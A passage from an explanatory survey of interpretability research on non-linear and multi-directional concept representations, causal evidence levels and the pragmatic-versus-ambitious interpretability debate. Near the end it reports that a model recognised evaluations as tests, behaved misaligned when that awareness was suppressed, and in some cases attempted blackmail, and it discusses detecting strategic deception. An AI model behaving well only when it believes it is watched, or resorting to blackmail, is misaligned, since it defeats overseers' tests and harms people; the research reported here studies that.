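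## Concepts that are not single directions

The steering methods in the last section add one vector, which assumes that the concept is represented by a single direction. A concept can have a definite location without being a single direction, for example if it occupies a plane in which no axis is special.

### A subspace without preferred axes

In-context learning is a language model's ability to infer a task from examples in its prompt. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple regression version of it. Each example pairs an input vector x with the answer y = w·x, where the weight vector w defines the task. The weight vectors for all tasks lie in the same subspace, so w = Uβ, where the r columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors and the r numbers in β specify the task.

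Suppose we know the covariance matrix Λ of the inputs, which have mean zero, and the average of y·x for each task.

1. For the task w = Uβ, this average is ΛUβ.
2. Multiplying by Λ⁻¹ gives Uβ, a vector in the shared subspace.
3. If the tasks vary in r independent ways, these vectors span the whole subspace.

The data therefore determine the subspace, but not the axes U. For any rotation or reflection R, the axes UR and the coordinates Rᵀβ describe the same tasks as U and β. For example, the tasks (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0) determine the plane of the first two coordinates, but axes turned 45 degrees within that plane describe both tasks equally well.

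We can still ask how many dimensions the subspace has, whether a given vector lies in it, and what angle two tasks form. Each task also has a definite vector. But we can't say what the second axis represents, because another choice of axes fits equally well. Linear ICA could single out axes if the entries of β were independent and non-Gaussian, but Tang and colleagues assume they are Gaussian.

The proof covers the regression model, not transformers. Tang and colleagues looked for a similar subspace in Llama-3-8B, using prompts whose examples share a factual relation and corrupted versions whose examples are inconsistent. Copying 68 to 73 of the activation's 4,096 dimensions from the intact prompt into the corrupted one restored 78.8% of the lost accuracy. Copying all the other dimensions restored none, and copying random subspaces of the same size had little effect.

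In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) consider blocks of coordinates that each represent one concept, and allow nonlinear changes of coordinates within a block. They prove that an invertible change of coordinates is guaranteed to preserve the link between concepts and blocks only if it transforms each block separately, apart from reordering coordinates. Under such a change, setting a whole block has the same meaning in both representations if we convert the values, but setting one coordinate inside a block may not.

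Their example of a harmful change starts with two binary concepts, x₁ and x₂, each in its own coordinate. The new coordinates are y₁, which is 1 if the concepts differ and 0 otherwise, and y₂ = x₂. To set x₁ to 0 without changing x₂, we must now copy the current value of y₂ into y₁, because no fixed value of y₁ works for every input.

### Days on a circle

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines when a feature needs several dimensions. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two independent parts, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together, such as different breeds of dog. A feature that can't be split in either way is irreducible.

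One way to search for irreducible features is to group sparse autoencoder features that point in similar directions. In GPT-2, this method revealed circles on which the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century appear in order. Mistral 7B also has circles for days and months.

If the days of the week are idealised as seven equally spaced points on a unit circle, no single vector can represent "one day later". Moving one day ahead is a rotation of 51.4 degrees, so the step from Monday to Tuesday and the step from Thursday to Friday point 154 degrees apart. The seven steps add up to zero, so a difference-in-means vector for "one day later" would be zero, even though position in the plane determines the day. A single day still has a reading direction. The dot product with Monday's vector is 1 for Monday and at most 0.62 for any other day, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out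 Monday.

A model might not use a circle found in its activations. GPT-2 has such circles, but it correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is", about as many as it would by guessing. Llama 3 8B answered 29 correctly and Mistral 7B answered 31. On 144 similar questions about months, Llama answered 143 correctly and Mistral answered 125. Engels and colleagues tested whether these two models use the circle.

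1. They reduced the activation at the day's token to five principal components and fitted a linear map from these to points on a circle.
2. They replaced the activation's position in the resulting plane with the point for a different day.
3. They set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts.
4. They measured how far the model's preference moved from the original answer to the answer for the new day.

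In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation. It usually worked better than replacing all five principal components, but that replacement left the rest of the activation unchanged, including any other trace of the original day. Step 3 removes such traces, so the experiment shows that the plane is enough to convey the day, but not that the model normally relies on it alone.

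Finding that a model represents a concept on a circle does not establish how later layers calculate with that concept. In 2026, Feucht and colleagues reported that Llama calculates with cyclic concepts using base-10 addition rather than the circle itself. Other researchers have found curved arrangements for other concepts, such as a helix for numbers.

Engels and colleagues also found that "very early on Monday" moves the activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moves it towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle might represent time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. Adding a clock time moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did.

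Another test used prompts that require an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next or previous day on the ring changed the predicted time by about a minute. An equally large step in a direction outside the ring, estimated from early and late times, changed it by one to two hours. The model does represent the time of day, but not as positions between the days on the ring.

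In sentences that were uncertain between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation moved inwards from one of the two days, not around the ring towards the other. When Gupta and colleagues moved an activation around the ring at layer 2, the output changed little near each day and quickly in between. At layer 28, near the output, the same movement had a smoother effect, which may explain why earlier work found smooth changes.

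They conclude that the model has seven discrete states arranged in a circle, which would limit what steering between two days can mean. But days are themselves discrete, so the result may not carry over to concepts such as colour. The researchers also acknowledge that low sensitivity is not yet a proven sign of a natural state.

### Storage by size

The circles still lie in a plane that a linear map can isolate. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found concepts that do not have separate subspaces. They trained gated recurrent networks to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens. These networks read one token at a time and update a single activation vector, so the whole sequence must fit into that vector.

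The smallest networks store a token in roughly the same direction at every position, but at a different scale. Similarly, the number 4.72 stores the digits 4, 7 and 2 at different scales. No threshold can separate the numbers whose second digit is 7 from the rest, because 0.7, 1.7 and 2.7 have numbers with other second digits between them. To read the second digit, we have to subtract the first. In much the same way, the network outputs the first token, receives it as its next input, and removes it from the activation, which leaves the second token as the largest. This way of storing tokens is called an onion representation.

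To test this explanation, they tried three ways of replacing tokens in the stored sequence. The first swaps a linear subspace for each position, and the second swaps one for each pair of neighbouring positions. The third adds the difference between two learned token vectors, scaled for the position. The table shows how often the network then produced the intended sequence.

| Hidden units | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Scaled difference |
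|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

In the smallest networks, only the third edit works. It adds a fixed vector for each position and pair of tokens, regardless of the rest of the sequence, so writing is close to linear even though reading is nonlinear. The example s + 2t in the first section had the same property. Consistent with this, linear probes and ordinary nonlinear probes failed to decode the whole sequence at once from the 64-unit networks, but decoders that removed one token at a time succeeded.

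The networks have only 48 or 64 dimensions for 270 combinations of token and position. Too few dimensions also made the best encoder nonlinear in Zhou and Klindt's theorem. But these are small recurrent networks trained on an artificial task, and larger ones learned a subspace for each position. The third edit also works in the larger networks, so we can't tell from its success alone which storage format a network uses.

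### One concept, several directions

A concept can also have a different direction for each kind of input, which Sonthalia and colleagues call fragmented linearity. They measured the steps in representation from "two" to "three" for images of dots, fingers, handwritten digits and spheres. In an image model trained on labelled categories, these steps had an average cosine of 0.45 to 0.59 with a direction estimated from the same kind of image. With a direction estimated from another kind, the average was either not detectably different from chance or at most 0.05. In SigLIP, which learns to match images with captions, the averages were 0.65 to 0.86 within a kind and 0.17 to 0.54 across kinds.

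A linear probe can miss this difference because a concept can have a perfect reading direction but no single writing direction, as in the first section's example with an interaction.

A concept's direction can carry over from one kind of image to another, and where it did in the study, it could also serve as a probe on the second kind. For all ten concepts, models with more consistent directions within each kind of image also tended to have more consistent directions across kinds, with rank correlations between 0.38 and 0.89.

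### The cost of allowing any map

Nonlinear maps can be used to search for concepts that may be stored nonlinearly. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that if these maps are unrestricted, the search can succeed whatever the network does.

Causal abstraction is a method for testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. An algorithm for the equality task, for example, receives four objects, checks whether the first two match, checks whether the last two match, and reports whether the two answers agree. Researchers train an invertible map φ from activations to new coordinates and assign some of these coordinates to each variable of the algorithm. They then replace a variable's coordinates with those from a run on another input, convert back with φ⁻¹, and let the network finish. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases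 in which the output matches the algorithm's prediction. Researchers usually restrict φ to rotations.

Sutter and colleagues prove that some φ gives a perfect match between any network and any algorithm for the same task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always give different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, suitable activations exist for producing every output.
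- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a spare neuron in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

A single layer is enough to explain the idea. Under the second assumption, we can choose a map φ that converts the activation for input x into two parts, the variable's value and a label that identifies x. If we replace the value with a different one from another input, we get a combination that no real input produces, so we can choose which activation φ⁻¹ assigns to it. We choose one for which the network outputs the algorithm's answer, so the map itself implements the algorithm as a lookup table.

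The fifth assumption excludes untrained networks, so the evidence about them comes from experiments. On the equality task, Sutter and colleagues compared two choices for φ: rotations and nonlinear maps built from reversible neural networks. With rotations, accuracy fell sharply at the third layer of a trained network, which could suggest that the variables are in earlier layers. With the nonlinear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect at every layer. It exceeded 80% even for an untrained network, where guessing would give about 50%.

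The language model experiments used the task of naming the recipient, as in the earlier example of Mary and John. The algorithm has one variable, the order of the names. An eight-layer nonlinear map reached nearly perfect accuracy on Pythia-410M throughout training and even before the first step, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. Rotations came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

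Flexible maps sometimes fail in practice. One algorithm for the equality task that copies the first object before computing the answer stayed near 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their nonlinear map was too small. More importantly, the theorem guarantees that a suitable φ exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data or that it works on new inputs. When the test sentences contained different names from the training sentences, the learned map failed on them.

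Philosophers have debated a similar problem since Putnam and Searle argued that physical systems trivially implement computations if implementation is defined loosely enough. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) respond by defining implementation relative to a class of maps, so the claim that a network implements an algorithm is incomplete until we say which maps count. They point out that in one network trained on the equality task, no groups of neurons matched the algorithm's variables, but a rotation was enough to reveal them. They also knew of no pretrained language model that stores a causal variable nonlinearly.

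### Which maps to allow

A claim about location is incomplete in the same way. The table shows which statements about the idealised circle of days remain true under different classes of maps.

| Maps allowed | Still true | No longer determined |
|---|---|---|
| Rotations and reflections | The days lie on a circle in a plane, equally spaced | Which axis comes first |
| Invertible linear maps | The days lie in a plane, in order around an ellipse | Roundness and equal spacing |
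| Any invertible map within the plane | Two coordinates together determine the day | The order of the days |
| Any invertible map of the whole activation | The activation determines the day | Whether any plane carries the day |

The last row is hardly a claim about location, because it would also be true of a layer that copied the input text.

Identifiability theorems can justify one of these choices. If two language models make the same predictions and meet the diversity condition of Roeder and colleagues, their last-layer representations differ only by an invertible linear map. We could therefore expect the days of the week to come in the same order in both models, but the circle they form in one might be an ellipse in the other. The probe that Engels and colleagues fitted is a linear map, so it would also work if the days lay on an ellipse.

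Another reason to favor linear maps is how a network uses its own activations. Geiger and colleagues note that neuroscientists often treat linear decoding as a sign that later stages can easily use the information. This does not exclude nonlinear maps, because several layers together can decode more than a single layer can. Csordás and colleagues tried scaling because they had seen the small networks' gates close gradually as the sequence went on, which would shrink the representations of later tokens.

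If neither theory nor mechanism settles which class of maps to use, we can test a class on new kinds of input and fit the same class to an untrained network. A map that works equally well before training is not evidence of what the network learned. On the naming task, the eight-layer map fails the untrained-network test, whereas the accuracy of rotations rose roughly in step with the model's own during training. But even rotations sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so they may also contribute part of the solution. Sutter and colleagues find the linear result more convincing but say they cannot justify this intuition formally. They advise using linear maps when there is an independent reason to expect linear storage, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity.

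## What each kind of evidence can support

The class of allowed maps is one of several things that claims about a concept's location usually leave unstated. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality Is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that every such claim should specify the following:

- the estimand, the quantity that would answer the question if we could compute it exactly
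- the intervention class, the changes to inputs, activations or weights that the claim is about
- the equivalence class that remains after the evidence is in

Probing estimates how well a classifier can predict the concept from activations, while steering estimates how much the output changes when we move the activation. Probing results alone therefore don't establish what steering would do.

The purpose determines how small the equivalence class must be. Joshi and colleagues suggest that binary classification needs a representation identified only up to an affine map, because affine maps preserve linear separability. Steering needs the concept's subspace to be separate from those of other concepts, and editing a single piece of knowledge needs a coordinate for each element. They leave open whether weaker guarantees would be enough in practice.

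### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. For sentiment, they look like this:

| Level | Question | What a positive result supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do activations at layer 12 predict a review's sentiment? | A probe can read sentiment at layer 12 | The model uses sentiment at layer 12 |
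| Intervention | Does adding a vector at layer 12 make the output more positive? | This edit changes sentiment on prompts like those tested | The vector is the model's only mechanism for sentiment, or works on other prompts |
| Counterfactual | Would this particular output have been positive if its activation had been different? | The change would have altered this output | The same change would alter other outputs |

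Evidence at one level does not justify a claim at the next without further assumptions. For example, a probe may succeed because an earlier layer represents something else, such as a star rating, that affects both the activation and the output. Intervening on the activation can show whether the activation itself affects the output.

The gap between intervention and counterfactual is easier to overlook. Suppose a steering vector raises the share of positive outputs from 50% to 70%. This could happen because 20% of all outputs changed from negative to positive and none changed back, or because 45% changed to positive and 25% to negative. The average effect is the same in both cases, so we can't infer from it how many individual outputs changed.

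Pearl's procedure for answering a counterfactual question is to infer everything else that determined the observed outcome, make the change, and recompute the outcome with the rest held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that activation patching performs only the middle step. This seems too strict for a change to a raw activation, because a network is a known program, and we can rerun the same prompt with the same weights and random numbers and change only the activation. The difficulty is real for a change to a concept, because a phrase like "if this review had been negative" doesn't specify whether the review's length and topic should stay the same or change as they usually do in negative reviews.

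Joshi and colleagues had a language model classify 186 claims from 50 papers to see how often papers claim more than their methods support. In 53.5% of the 185 claims they could score, the wording suggested a higher level than the method supported. In 12.4% it was two levels higher, as when a paper uses a probing result to say that a model "encodes" a concept. These figures depend on treating "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, although many researchers use it to mean only that a probe can read the concept. Treating such conventional phrases more leniently lowers the 53.5% figure to 47%. Seven language models agreed only moderately on the size of the gaps (0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

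### What a component does

An intervention can show that a direction affects the output without showing what the direction does. Hu and colleagues call the first causal relevance and the second causal role, and they illustrate the difference with examples from neuroscience. Temporarily silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to the region recover. The temporary silencing had also disturbed downstream circuits. In language models too, later components partly compensate when researchers remove some attention heads, so the measured effect reflects the rest of the network as well as the missing heads.

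Redundancy can completely hide a component's role. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, both halves of its brain show preparatory activity. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, the activity there recovered quickly, but when they silenced both, it had not recovered by the end of the delay before the movement. If they had silenced only one half, they could have concluded that the activity didn't matter. Similarly, deleting one of two directions that carry a concept may leave the output unchanged even if the model uses both.

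Hu and colleagues therefore recommend stating what operation a component is thought to perform and predicting what should change, where, and what should stay the same. For example, if a direction carries only sentiment, steering along it should change a review's judgement of a restaurant but not which restaurant it describes. They also treat the choice of object as a hypothesis, so a researcher who finds a direction should check whether single neurons or a larger subspace explain the behavior better, and whether the result depends on the method of measurement.

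### When two concepts never vary apart

The variation an investigator can observe or produce also limits what they can identify. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference.

In the running example, h = s·a + t·b, let s be sentiment and t be topic, with t = +1 for restaurants and −1 for films. Suppose every restaurant review in the data is positive and every film review is negative. Then only two activations occur, a + b = (1.6, 0.8) and its negative. Any vector w with w·(a + b) = 1 predicts both sentiment and topic perfectly. A positive film review, with activation a − b = (0.4, −0.8), would distinguish vectors that predict sentiment from those that predict topic.

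| Probe | Output on the original data | Output on a positive film review |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.75), the reading direction of sentiment | Correct | +1 |
| (0, 1.25), the reading direction of topic | Correct | −1 |
| (0.5, 0.25), the shortest vector that fits | Correct | 0 |

No number of additional reviews of the original kind would help, but one positive film review is enough, because w must then satisfy both w·a = 1 and w·b = 0. The limitation therefore comes from the data, not the network, and an investigator can remove it by writing new reviews.

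Sparse shift autoencoders can't separate such concepts either. The same problem affects labels. Joshi and colleagues point out that if honest examples are also more formal, a direction that matches "honesty" may match "formality" equally well. The label therefore depends on the examples used to test the direction as well as on the direction itself.

### Counting explanations in small networks

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues counted how many explanations fit a network small enough to search almost exhaustively. The network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1.

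They searched in two ways. In one search, they ran every possible circuit (a part of the network) on its own and kept those that computed XOR without error. They then looked for ways to label each neuron in these circuits with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fits the neuron's activations. In the other search, they started with two formulas for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that could represent the formulas' intermediate values. A match had to have perfect interchange intervention accuracy, the score explained in the previous section.

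| What they counted | Number with a perfect score |
|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR | 85 |
| Ways to label those circuits with gates | 45,543, or about 536 per circuit |
| Ways to match the two formulas to neurons | 159 |

As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches rose from 8 to 3,700. These are undercounts, because the researchers skipped the densest circuits. Fewer than 2% of networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

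Some of these explanations differ less than one might expect from the totals. One circuit in another XOR network had 24 labellings, two of which differ only in the output gate. If p and q are the values of the two neurons before the gate, one labelling makes it "not p" and the other "q and not p". These disagree only when p and q are both 0, which none of the four possible inputs produces. An experimenter could set both neurons to 0 and see which labelling is right, so a wider class of interventions would remove this ambiguity. The interchange test was also quite selective, rejecting 52 of 56 formulas for XOR in the same network.

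Preferring simpler explanations still left four formulas in these experiments, so it is hard to justify calling any one of them "the" algorithm. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that tiny networks that compute logic gates are weak evidence about language models, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why.

### Does uniqueness matter?

If an explanation only has to predict or control behavior, having many good ones may be harmless. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) takes this position. The company's interpretability team gave up on completely reverse-engineering networks and now judges methods by proxy tasks, which are measurable problems in current models that stand in for problems expected in future ones.

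Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, showed no misaligned behavior on the company's existing tests, but it had become much better at recognising that they were tests. When researchers at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to roughly 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. The researchers understood little about how the model represented being tested, and they didn't need to prove that the vector was unique.

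For a fixed model and a tested range of inputs, the pragmatic position is hard to dispute. If a probe makes no errors on 1,000 inputs drawn at random from those it will be used on, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 0.3%, whatever its weights represent. Even the probe (0.5, 0.25) is good enough as long as sentiment and topic always vary together.

New kinds of input are a greater risk. The same probe gives no answer on a positive film review, and no test on the original kind of review could have revealed this. Google DeepMind recommends testing on different distributions for this reason. Its example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, which could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. The team also expected probes built on sparse autoencoder features to generalise better to new kinds of input, but found that they mostly did not.

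Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out other explanations that would also succeed there but fail on the real goal. In their view, the sparse autoencoder probes failed because the training data did not determine which features should generalise. This explanation is plausible, but it came after the fact, and they acknowledge that they have yet to use their framework to predict failures in advance.

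The Sonnet example also depends on what the vector contains. If it carries concepts related to misbehavior as well as awareness of tests, subtracting it might cause misbehavior instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind considers this unlikely but says that researchers should check for it. The team also reports that several vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests but, unlike others, did not lead it to attempt blackmail. Vectors with the same effect on mentions of tests can therefore lead us to judge the model differently.

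When a model is retrained, a pragmatist can estimate a new vector and test it again, which takes little work if labelled examples are available. It is harder to know whether the method itself will still work. Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) argues that people who don't know why a method works cannot tell when it will stop working. Gao wants to understand networks completely, which is a larger goal than identifying concept directions, and he concedes that every current technique scores zero on the strongest measures of understanding. Google DeepMind answers that nobody can study future models directly, so testing methods on the most relevant current models is one of the best ways to predict which methods will work later.

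Claims that a concept is absent are the most difficult for both sides. A single successful probe shows that a concept is readable, but a failed probe rules out only one kind of classifier on one dataset. The erasure experiments showed that nonlinear classifiers can often recover a concept that linear ones miss. Neel Nanda, a leading pragmatist, accepts in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that errors in current tools prevent very confident conclusions, even if models cannot deliberately hide their thoughts. Seeking complete understanding would not easily solve this problem either. One reply to Gao's essay objects that a perfect answer to a question about a model would require showing that no hidden structure anywhere in it changes the answer.

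An identifiability theorem could in principle support a claim of absence, because it covers every representation that fits the evidence. But it applies only to concepts that vary in the data, and only if its assumptions hold in the network. Testing those assumptions requires the same kind of experiments on new inputs that pragmatists recommend.
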